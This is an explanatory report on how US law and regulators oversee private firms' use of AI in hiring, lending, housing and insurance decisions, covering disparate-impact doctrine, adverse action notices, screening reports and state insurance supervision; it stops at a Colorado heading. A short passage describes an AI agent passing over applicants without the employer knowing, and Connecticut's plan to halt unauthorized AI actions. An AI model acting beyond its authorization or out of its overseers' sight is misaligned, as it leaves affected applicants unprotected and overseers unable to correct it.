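# Oversight of High-Stakes AI Decisions by Private Firms in the United States

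## The decisions at issue and the laws that already apply

Private firms in the United States use software, increasingly sold as artificial intelligence (AI), to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, an insurance policy or a lease. A decision is consequential if it materially affects a person's access to, or terms for, a job, home, loan, insurance or similar necessity, so charging 19% interest on a car loan instead of 8% can qualify. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from January 1, 2027, covers even decisions in which a manager has the last word, as long as the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

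Such a decision usually involves four parties. The applicant supplies the data and is affected by the result. The deployer is the firm that uses the software to decide about people, meaning the employer, lender, insurer or landlord. The developer, or vendor, builds the software or sells it to deployers. The fourth party is a company that licenses out a general-purpose language model and may never learn how it is used, for example that a hospital is ranking nurses with it. Lawmakers call the software automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other output for use in deciding about a person. Most of the older statutes put their duties on the deployer, but the vendor holds the design documents, the test results and, often, records from many deployers.

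### Where software enters, and how often

In hiring, software compares each résumé with the job description and ranks the applicants. Some employers add questions that screen people out automatically, or recorded interviews that the software scores. A recruiter with 600 applications for one post reads from the top of the list, so a low rank works as a rejection even though nobody chose to reject that person.

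A lender orders a credit report, computes a score from the applicant's debts and payment history, and uses software to approve the loan, refuse it or pass the file to an underwriter. Another model may set the interest rate. Insurers use software in deciding whether to offer a policy, what to charge, and whether to pay a claim. Landlords often buy a report from a screening firm, which searches credit files, eviction filings and criminal records for the applicant's name and returns a score or a recommendation. If the firm matches the name to another person's eviction, the landlord may reject the applicant because of it.

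The firmest figures on AI use come from insurance, because state commissioners can survey the companies they supervise. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) reported that 84% of health insurers in a 16-state survey used AI or machine learning in some capacity. Its earlier surveys, summarized in Hilton's *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*, reported 88% for auto insurers, 70% for home insurers and 58% for life insurers. These percentages do not show a trend, because the surveys counted different things. The earlier figures include companies that were only interested in AI. The health survey, according to NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), deliberately counted generalized linear models, a conventional statistical method that the auto and home surveys had left out. Using AI "in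 some capacity" also does not necessarily mean using it to make decisions about policyholders.

Comparable official counts for employers, lenders and landlords are hard to find. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), the former chair of the federal employment regulator, writes that many workers now apply through AI screeners. This fits what vendors advertise, but Burrows gives no figure.

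### What federal law covers and what it leaves out

Congress has passed no general statute on private firms' use of AI to make decisions about people. No cross-sector federal rule requires a firm to tell applicants that software scored them, test the software for bias before using it, explain the result, or offer human review. Older statutes do apply, each covering a type of transaction or information regardless of the technology the firm uses. Federal agencies took the position that existing laws apply to AI in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued under the Biden administration.

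| Sector | Main statute | Public enforcer | Can the person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964); Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967); Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Yes, after filing a charge with the EEOC |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), bank regulators, Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Justice Department | Yes |
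| Renting, home buying, home loans | Fair Housing Act (1968) | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Justice Department | Yes |
| Any of these, if the firm uses a consumer report | Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) | CFPB, FTC | Yes for many duties, but most courts bar suits over a missing adverse action notice |
| Insurance | State insurance codes | State insurance commissioners | Varies by state, often no |
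| Most businesses outside banking and insurance | FTC Act, on unfair or deceptive practices (1914) | FTC | No, though many similar state laws allow it |

The last column matters because public enforcers bring few cases. The employment law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 substantive EEOC lawsuits, across all kinds of workplace discrimination, in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026.

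Two of the statutes give people information as well as protection from bias. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice with its reasons. The CFPB rewrote parts of its credit rules in 2026 but did not change that duty. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers consumer reporting agencies, which assemble information on people for others to use in credit, hiring, insurance or tenancy decisions. A landlord or employer that turns someone down because of an agency's report must name the agency, and the applicant can then get the file and dispute errors in it.

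Several kinds of decisions fall outside these statutes. The most ordinary is a simple mistake. Suppose an employer's software misreads a résumé and ranks a qualified welder 400th, for reasons unrelated to race, sex, age or disability. The welder generally has no federal claim. The welder also has no right to an explanation, because the employer did not refuse credit and received the résumé directly. That would change if a court treated the vendor's score as a consumer report, as applicants have begun to argue in lawsuits.

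Existing laws also leave a gap for workers who are not employees. Title VII protects employees and job applicants at employers with 15 or more workers, and the age discrimination statute applies to employers with 20 or more. Drivers and couriers who work as independent contractors can still sue under a Reconstruction-era civil rights law, but only for race discrimination, and they must prove intent. Colorado's new law also covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship.

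Advertising is a third gap. Software that selects who sees a credit card offer affects who applies, but Colorado's law excludes advertising and marketing. In 2026 the CFPB also narrowed its rule against discouraging would-be borrowers, which still covers statements and images but no longer covers "acts or practices" such as targeting. Auto and life insurance are almost entirely outside the scope of the federal civil rights statutes in the table, so applicants for those policies depend on state law.

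Title VII may not cover the vendor. It binds employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs, and a company that sells ranking software does not clearly belong to any of these groups. The company that trained the underlying model is even less likely to be covered.

### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. For example, an employer might set its software to reject everyone over 60. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, regardless of motive. In lending law, this is called the "effects test".

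The leading case on disparate impact, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), concerned a power company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even though the company had not intended to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A worker must now first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

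Software can easily give rise to this kind of claim. A developer who never enters applicants' ages can still build a model that favors recent graduation dates, and so tends to favor younger applicants. The 2024 joint statement attributed the problem to skewed or unrepresentative data, data that correlate with protected traits, models whose workings even their developers may not understand, and developers who do not foresee where customers will use the product.

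The sharpest legal dispute in the field is over whether disparate-impact doctrine will survive in its present form, and the answer differs by sector. In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that impact should count only where it suggests likely intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office's main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers into race-based choices, as when New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and workers can still sue.

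The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that on July 21, 2026 the CFPB's credit rules stopped recognizing the effects test, the basis for disparate-impact claims. A federal suit seeks to overturn the change. For now, a borrower who wants to bring an impact claim over a credit card, car loan or personal loan must rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the statute. Borrowers can still bring impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. HUD (2026) has proposed deleting its own rules on these claims, but that would not undo the Court's decision. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state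 civil rights protections.

### A worked example

Lawyers and statisticians usually begin with selection rates. If an employer's software advances 80 of 1,000 older applicants and 120 of 1,000 younger ones, the rates are 8% and 12%, and the selection ratio is 8 divided by 12, or 0.67.

The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here four-fifths of 12% is 9.6%, so the employer would have had to advance 96 older applicants to meet the benchmark.

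The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age, so the ratio is only a rule of thumb in an age case. The age statute also differs in letting an employer defend itself by showing a reasonable factor other than age, and two federal appeals courts have held that it allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants.

A ratio alone cannot show whether a gap is more than chance. Statisticians compare the gap with its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce if the software treated both groups alike. The overall rate is 10%, so the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 1.34 percentage points. The 4-point gap is about 3 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000. Courts have tended to become suspicious when a gap reaches two or three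 standard errors.

If the rates stay the same but each group has only 100 applicants, the software advances 8 older applicants and 12 younger ones. The ratio is still 0.67, but the standard error grows to about 4.2 points, so the gap is only 0.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. At these rates, an employer would need roughly 450 applicants in each group for the gap to reach two standard errors, and many employers never get that many for one kind of job.

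So one employer's records may prove nothing even when the vendor's prove a good deal. If ten employers of that size use the same software with the same settings and see similar rates, their combined records are equivalent to those in the first example. When an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines allow agencies to consider how the same procedure worked in similar circumstances elsewhere.

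Pooled records from different employers can show a disparity that exists at none of them. Suppose one employer advances 20% of all applicants and draws 800 younger and 200 older ones, while another advances 5% and draws 200 younger and 800 older. Each employer advances younger and older applicants at the same rate, but in the combined records younger applicants advance at 17% and older ones at 8%, a ratio of 0.47. A sound analysis compares the groups within each employer first, then combines the results. Very large samples can also make trivial gaps statistically significant. With a million applicants in each group, rates of 10.0% and 10.1% differ by more than two standard errors, at a ratio of 0.99.

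The benchmark may soon lose its official standing. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's timetable projected final action in November 2026 and effect in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared by early December. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), from the employment firm Constangy, points out that disparate impact liability would outlast the Guidelines. The standard-error calculation does not depend on them either.

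### Four channels of oversight, and AI agents

Oversight of these decisions comes through four channels. Sector regulators, such as the CFPB and the state insurance commissioners, apply the statutes in the table to the firms they supervise. State legislatures have begun to write laws on ADMT itself, imposing duties such as notice, correction of wrong data and human review. Private lawsuits let injured people seek damages and, through discovery, see records that a notice would not include. Contracts between vendors and deployers set out who tests the software, who keeps the records and who pays if a court finds discrimination, often through an indemnity clause, in which one firm agrees to cover another's legal losses. Some industry groups and members of Congress would prefer a single national rule, which could displace (preempt) state laws on the subject.

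All four developed around software that produces an output for a person to act on. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as sending messages, ordering reports or making offers, with little or no human approval of each step. An employer might tell one to fill a warehouse job. The agent searches online profiles, writes to forty people, orders background reports on the first six to reply and books interviews with three of them. The other thirty-four may get no rejection letter and have no score to dispute, and the employer may not know that the agent passed them over.

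## The case for existing federal law in lending, hiring and housing

When an employer uses an AI agent to fill a warehouse job, Title VII protects rejected applicants just as it would if a manager had read every résumé. Title VII and other existing statutes regulate conduct, such as refusing a loan because of race or selling a false report about a tenant, and they apply whatever tool a firm uses. Many lawyers and officials therefore see no need for Congress to pass a law on AI.

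The Department of Justice and eight other departments and agencies, including the CFPB, EEOC, FTC and HUD, expressed this view most clearly in a joint statement on April 4, 2024. They declared that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices".

A law about AI needs a definition of AI, and firms will argue that their software falls outside it. The Fair Housing Act avoids this problem because it applies equally to a landlord who sorts applications by hand and one who buys a score. Courts also have fifty years of decisions on who must prove what under existing law, while a new statute would start with none. Software can be easier to test than a manager's hunch, because an investigator can run the same application twice with one detail changed. A firm whose model is too complicated to explain is still bound by its legal duties, and must use a different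 model if it cannot meet them with that one.

The joint statement never had legal force of its own, and much of the policy around it is gone. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on AI that the statement cites, and the EEOC took its AI guidance off its website. Most of the statutes the statement describes have not changed, but its treatment of disparate impact no longer matches what the main agencies do.

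### The reasons a lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives applicants the right to know why a lender refused them. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to send its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B, the CFPB's rules under the Act, requires the lender to name the principal factors that it actually scored. Stating only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

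With a traditional scorecard, a lender can find the main reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Suppose applicants who barely qualify average 125 points for existing debt, 120 for length of credit history, 80 for recent applications and 80 for income, a total of 405. A refused applicant gets 75, 100, 70 and 85, a total of 330. The largest shortfalls are 50 points for debt and 20 for credit history, so the lender lists those reasons first.

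Machine-learning models make the subtraction ambiguous because their inputs interact. Suppose a model raises the estimated risk of default by 12 percentage points for an applicant with both heavy debts and a new job, but not at all for an applicant with only one of them. If we start with an applicant who has neither and add the debts first, the risk rises only when we add the job, so the job looks like the reason. If we add the job first, the debts look like the reason. A common technique, Shapley values, averages over the possible orders and assigns 6 points to each. This convention is defensible, but two lenders with the same model can still honestly send different reasons.

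The CFPB issued two circulars on how it interprets the law when lenders use complex models. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm to excuse a vague notice. In 2023 it addressed lenders that choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a model marks an applicant down for their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an accurate reason. A lender that cuts a credit line because of where a customer shops must be more specific than "purchasing history".

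A circular creates no new legal duty, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can withdraw its guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. Whatever weight the bureau now gives the two circulars, the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from a section of Regulation B that the bureau left unchanged in 2026. The strongest evidence for relying on existing law is that a rule from the 1970s requires lenders to explain decisions made with models that did not exist then.

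ECOA's requirement that lenders give reasons works less well for prices than for denials. A person who asks for a car loan at 8% and accepts a counteroffer at 19% has no right under ECOA to an explanation, because an accepted counteroffer doesn't count as an adverse action. Separate credit-reporting rules require the lender to tell borrowers when a credit report led to materially worse terms, but many lenders meet that duty by sending every applicant a credit score and general information about it.

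### Accuracy and disputes in screening reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates the information used in a decision. A tenant or employment screening firm that counts as a consumer reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". This standard applies whether software or a clerk matches the records. In 2018 the FTC alleged that the screening firm RealPage had used loose criteria to connect applicants with criminal records. Its software could match an applicant to a record based on an exact last name and an inexact first name, middle name or date of birth. RealPage paid $3 million to settle.

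Before an employer rejects an applicant based on a consumer report, it must give them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights, then allow time for a reply. A landlord can reject the applicant first and send the notice afterward. In either case, if the applicant disputes an entry, the reporting agency generally has 30 days to reinvestigate and must delete what it cannot verify. The landlord has usually rented out the apartment by the time the agency removes another person's eviction from the applicant's file.

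The Act also does little about information that is accurate but a poor basis for a decision. If a landlord files for eviction by mistake and drops the case a week later, a report that records both events correctly can still lower the tenant's score. The screening firm has no general duty to show that its score predicts whether people pay their rent.

In 2021 the CFPB advised that matching records by name alone falls short of the accuracy standard, but it withdrew that advice, along with other guidance, in May 2025. Applicants can still sue over inaccurate reports, and a willful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per person even without proof of financial loss. In a class action over one faulty matching rule, those damages can exceed any fine an agency is likely to seek.

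### iTutorGroup and the easy case

An early test in hiring came in 2022, when the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. According to the agency, the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. One of them became suspicious, resubmitted the same application with a more recent birth date, and got an interview.

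The company settled in August 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing. An even split among 200 people would give each about $1,800. The company also agreed to adopt new policies and training, invite rejected applicants to reapply, and accept years of monitoring if it resumed hiring in the United States.

The settlement supports the existing-law view, since the EEOC needed only the age discrimination statute of 1967. But it was an easy case because the software applied a fixed cutoff to a birth date, which is clear disparate treatment, and the allegation did not involve machine learning. Few employers today would write such a rule. A model that has learned to favor recent graduates raises a harder problem and usually calls for disparate-impact doctrine.

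Housing law is similarly broad in principle. According to the joint statement, the Justice Department told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening services that use algorithms. Tenants, not the department, had brought that case.

### Bank examiners and model risk

Banks face extra oversight because examiners can review their models before anyone complains. From 2011, examiners used guidance on model risk, meaning the losses and bad decisions that result from a faulty or misused model. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced that guidance.

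The new guidance, which the OCC summarized in *Model Risk Management* (2026), still calls for a bank to test a model while building it, have it validated for sound design, compare its predictions with what happened, and do the same for products it buys from vendors. But the agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance, and they expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, including its appendix on compliance.

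The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they considered both novel and fast-changing. The guidance still covers other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. So it covers a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default, but not a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends refusal. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that banks must work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI. In April the agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

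Even at its strictest, model-risk guidance mainly protected banks. A model that predicts defaults accurately can satisfy an examiner worried about losses and still refuse one group far more often than another. The guidance never applied to nonbank lenders, including many online ones.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Both the Biden and the Trump administrations have treated civil rights law as binding on firms that use software, but they disagree over how much that law forbids. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the Justice Department, the objection behind the order is that this kind of liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

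After the order, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations on federally funded programs in December 2025, and HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact rules for housing. The OCC removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair lending examinations, as the law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The order also led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact from their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

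The largest change for lenders is the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on April 22, 2026. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal as written. Since July 21, Regulation B has stated that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs meant for underserved groups.

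Suppose a lender's model predicts more defaults among people with prepaid phone plans, and Black applicants are more likely to have such plans. Under the old version of Regulation B, a rejected applicant could bring a disparate-impact claim much like a worker's under Title VII. Under the new version, a neutral factor is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favor or disfavor a group. If nobody at the lender chose the phone plan variable or knew about it, the applicant has no claim under the regulation.

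Supporters of the rule think that result is right. They told the bureau that lenders already have every incentive to lend to people who will repay, and that fear of liability makes them avoid new methods that might widen access to credit. The bureau shared the worry that lenders would design policies around race. Opponents replied that the bureau had offered no example of a lender doing so. They added that credit differs from a job or a college place because approving one applicant does not mean refusing another. That last point is a strong answer to the constitutional objection, but a weaker one to the claim that the effects test discourages innovation.

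### What the credit statute means

The CFPB concluded from ECOA's wording that the law reaches only intentional discrimination. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it held that an antidiscrimination law covers such claims if its wording concerns the results of conduct as well as the motives behind it, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and Title VII and the age discrimination statute refer to actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, but has no such phrase.

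Critics first point to the statute's wording. The Supreme Court used ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, its first disparate-impact decision, only three years before Congress passed the Act. The Act also requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which makes most sense if some violations are unintentional. The bureau replies that intent comes in degrees and includes recklessness.

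The critics' best textual argument may be another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. It prohibits discrimination "because of race" in real estate lending and contains no language about effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB responds that the section also exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. This answer is coherent, but it means that two federal laws with nearly the same wording apply to the same mortgage and only one allows disparate-impact claims.

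Past practice also supports disparate-impact claims under ECOA. The Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, citing a 1976 Senate report that named *Griggs* as a guide for courts. In 1994, as NCLC recounts, the Justice Department, HUD, the Federal Reserve and five other federal bodies jointly acknowledged such claims. Congress amended the Act several times without removing them, and bills to limit it to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997.

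By the bureau's count, however, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims without analyzing the text, and two more have assumed without deciding that the claims exist. By the bureau's own account, Congress also had the 1976 reports in front of it when it reenacted the whole statute that year. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of the rule, that the reports came two years after Congress wrote the operative words.

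On balance, the wording favors the government, though the history favors the critics. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so neither the government's new reading nor its old one binds them. The current Supreme Court tends to put text first. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the government.

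Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington on May 27, 2026, together with the community group Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test models for bias. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so it is in force. The two sides will finish filing their arguments on January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

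### The June 2026 opinion on hiring

In employment, the government could not use the same argument, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Instead, the June 9, 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel narrows each step of the claim. It presumes that tests, background checks and similar procedures are job related. It also requires a worker to tie the disparity to one specific practice, from the first filing onward, and to prove that an alternative would serve the employer equally well, with cost taken into account.

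Applied to résumé software, this would defeat most claims. An employer could defend a ranking tool by showing that it helps sort many applications. The worker would then have to identify a better tool, usually without knowing how the first one works. One provision of the 1991 law does help workers by allowing a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This suits a model whose inputs cannot be analyzed separately.

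The opinion fits poorly with *Griggs*. Its examples of presumptively job-related requirements include aptitude tests and high school graduation, which are similar to the requirements the Supreme Court struck down in that 1971 case. The office answers that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect, so intentional discrimination was a serious possibility. But the trial court had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court still ruled for the workers.

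The office also concluded that the EEOC acts unlawfully when it demands validation studies, which show whether a test predicts job performance. Small employers have a fair complaint about the paperwork, since the Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one common type of study. But the validation requirement was the main federal pressure on employers to find out whether their hiring software works, and nothing has replaced it.

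In a footnote, the office declined to address age claims, reasoning that age classifications do not face the same constitutional scrutiny as racial ones. Federal disparate-impact law for older applicants is therefore the same as it was before June, and it is still uncertain whether the law covers people who have not yet been hired.

Employers now have to decide whether to keep checking their tools for bias. An employer that finds a gap between groups and throws out the results risks a suit from the people who did well, as happened to New Haven over its firefighters' exam. Comparing models before using any of them is safer, because the Supreme Court's ruling in that case left employers free to consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to all groups.

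### What private plaintiffs and states can still enforce

Intentional discrimination, inaccurate reports and refusing credit without giving reasons all remain unlawful everywhere. The table shows the status of disparate-impact claims in early December 2026.

| Decision | Basis in federal law | Position of the federal agencies | Who can still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, by race or sex | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | The EEOC has dropped the theory | Workers and applicants |
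| Hiring, by age | Age discrimination statute | The June opinion does not address it | Employees; courts have turned away applicants |
| Renting and home loans | Fair Housing Act | HUD has proposed repealing its own rules | Tenants and borrowers |
| Other credit | Disputed under ECOA | The CFPB denies that the claim exists | Borrowers who persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading |

Borrowers who bring such claims over other credit face a further obstacle, because ECOA protects a lender that acts in good faith under an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued over a model it used in late 2026 can invoke that protection even if the challenge to the rule succeeds in 2027, so part of the loss may be permanent.

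Federal enforcement also depends on an agency's leadership and funding. In September 2026, after a coalition of state attorneys general sued, a federal court ruled that the CFPB must remain lawfully funded (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026). The ruling keeps the bureau open but does not require it to bring fair lending cases.

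States can do more. By NCLC's count, every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, and several, including New York and Massachusetts, offer strong protection. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland added the disparate-impact doctrine to its housing law in May 2026.

Massachusetts has used existing law to challenge a lender's AI model, without any AI statute. In July 2025, Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the state's attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model had used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

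National banks are harder for states to investigate. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that states can sue these banks under state fair lending laws but cannot subpoena their records before suing. A state attorney general who suspects that a national bank's model discriminates must therefore sue before seeing how the model works.

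## The case for supervision by state insurance regulators

An insurance commissioner can examine how an insurer's model works without suing. An insurer needs a license in each state where it does business, and the commissioner who grants it can send examiners to inspect records and question staff even if no one has complained. An insurer that refuses risks losing its license. State insurance departments also run market conduct examinations, which look at how a company sells policies, sets prices and pays claims, whereas bank examiners review models mainly for risks to the bank.

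Commissioners also review many prices. Auto and home insurers generally file their rates with the state, along with the rules used to set them. Some states must approve a new rate before the insurer can charge it, while others let the insurer charge it once filed. Life insurers generally file their policy forms but not their prices, so a commissioner who wants to see a life insurer's underwriting model has to ask for it.

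The legal standard for insurers is broader than the one in hiring. As NAIC (2023) summarizes state law, insurers' decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". If an insurer refuses a policy because its software misread a medical record, as the employer's software misread the welder's résumé, the commissioner can object to the mistake without connecting it to race or sex.

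### Why the states regulate insurance

In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court held that an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, which left insurance regulation to the states. The Court reversed itself in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), exposing insurers to federal antitrust law. Within a year, Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, under which a federal statute does not override a state insurance law unless the federal statute specifically concerns insurance.

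Congress has legislated on some kinds of insurance. The Affordable Care Act lets health insurers in the individual and small-group markets vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, location and family size, so they can make little use of a pricing model to charge customers different prices. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 keeps states from regulating a health plan as insurance if the employer pays the claims itself and hires an insurer only to process them. Such plans cover more than half of the workers who get health coverage through a job. If the insurer's software recommends refusing one of these workers an operation, the state commissioner can usually do little about it.

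### The national model bulletin

The commissioners coordinate through the NAIC, which writes model laws and guidance but cannot bind any state. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, for commissioners to issue in their own states. The bulletin relies on the kinds of law states already had and creates no new offense. Those laws cover unfair trade practices, claims settlement, corporate governance, property and casualty rates, and examinations.

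The NAIC expects each insurer to have a written program for any AI that makes or supports regulated decisions, with senior managers who answer to the board for it. The program should follow each system from design to retirement, cover every stage of the business from marketing to claims, and include a process for telling customers that AI is in use. Controls should be proportionate to the possible harm, so a tool that recommends denying claims needs tighter controls than one that sorts mail. An insurer that uses a vendor's software should check that the resulting decisions meet the standards that bind the insurer. It should also seek contract terms that give it audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators, but only "where appropriate and available". A small insurer may not be able to get those terms from a large vendor.

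NAIC intentionally omitted formal definitions of bias and harm, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. It defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates existing insurance standards, so the definition adds nothing to those standards. NAIC encourages insurers to test for bias but does not require it.

According to NAIC (2026), 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin by May 1, 2026. California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance. The other 22 states, including Florida, Georgia and Ohio, appear on neither list, though their ordinary insurance laws still apply to decisions made with AI.

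New York's July 2024 guidance is stricter about testing but covers only underwriting and pricing. The state's financial regulator expects an insurer to test its own model by following much the same steps as a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, ending with a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

### What examiners can ask for

In March 2026, twelve states began testing a standard questionnaire for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The August draft from NAIC (2026) begins with a count of the AI systems and models a company uses in each part of its business, including prior authorization, in which a health insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. The count separates generalized linear models, which insurers have long used to set rates, from generative and agentic AI and from other machine learning. Examiners can therefore distinguish a company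 that uses decades-old statistical methods from one that uses a language model in its claims department, which NAIC's industry surveys did not always make possible.

The remaining parts cover the company's written program, its high-risk models and their data. For a high-risk model, the examiner can ask who built it, whether the insurer can modify it, when it was last tested, and whether a regulator has ever taken action over it. The data sheet lists 24 types of information, including driving behavior, aerial images, education level and voice analysis.

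States can choose whether to use the questionnaire and can change it. The company sets its own criteria for high risk, although the examiner can ask for its reasoning. Staffing is another constraint. According to minutes from NAIC (2026), the drafters kept a single tool for financial and consumer examiners because of a "lack of regulatory resources", but left open the possibility of splitting it later. NAIC planned to consider a final version at its November 2026 meeting.

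The power to demand records matters most when companies' assurances are vague. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's working group in August that the most consistent answer he gets about AI governance is that a human is in the loop, but that he had seen little documentation. He suggested that a company should be able to produce an example of a person challenging the software's result, changing it or stopping the process. An examiner, unlike a rejected applicant, can insist on seeing such an example.

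Commissioners have less power over the vendors. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a proposed registry of companies that supply data and models to insurers. Registration would not be a license, and insurers would still have to vet their vendors. But the registry could show regulators where many insurers depend on the same supplier. As Imsirovic pointed out, one weakness can then affect many companies at once.

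Connecticut adopted the bulletin in 2024 and now wants to go further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on December 4 that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI.

### Colorado's insurance law

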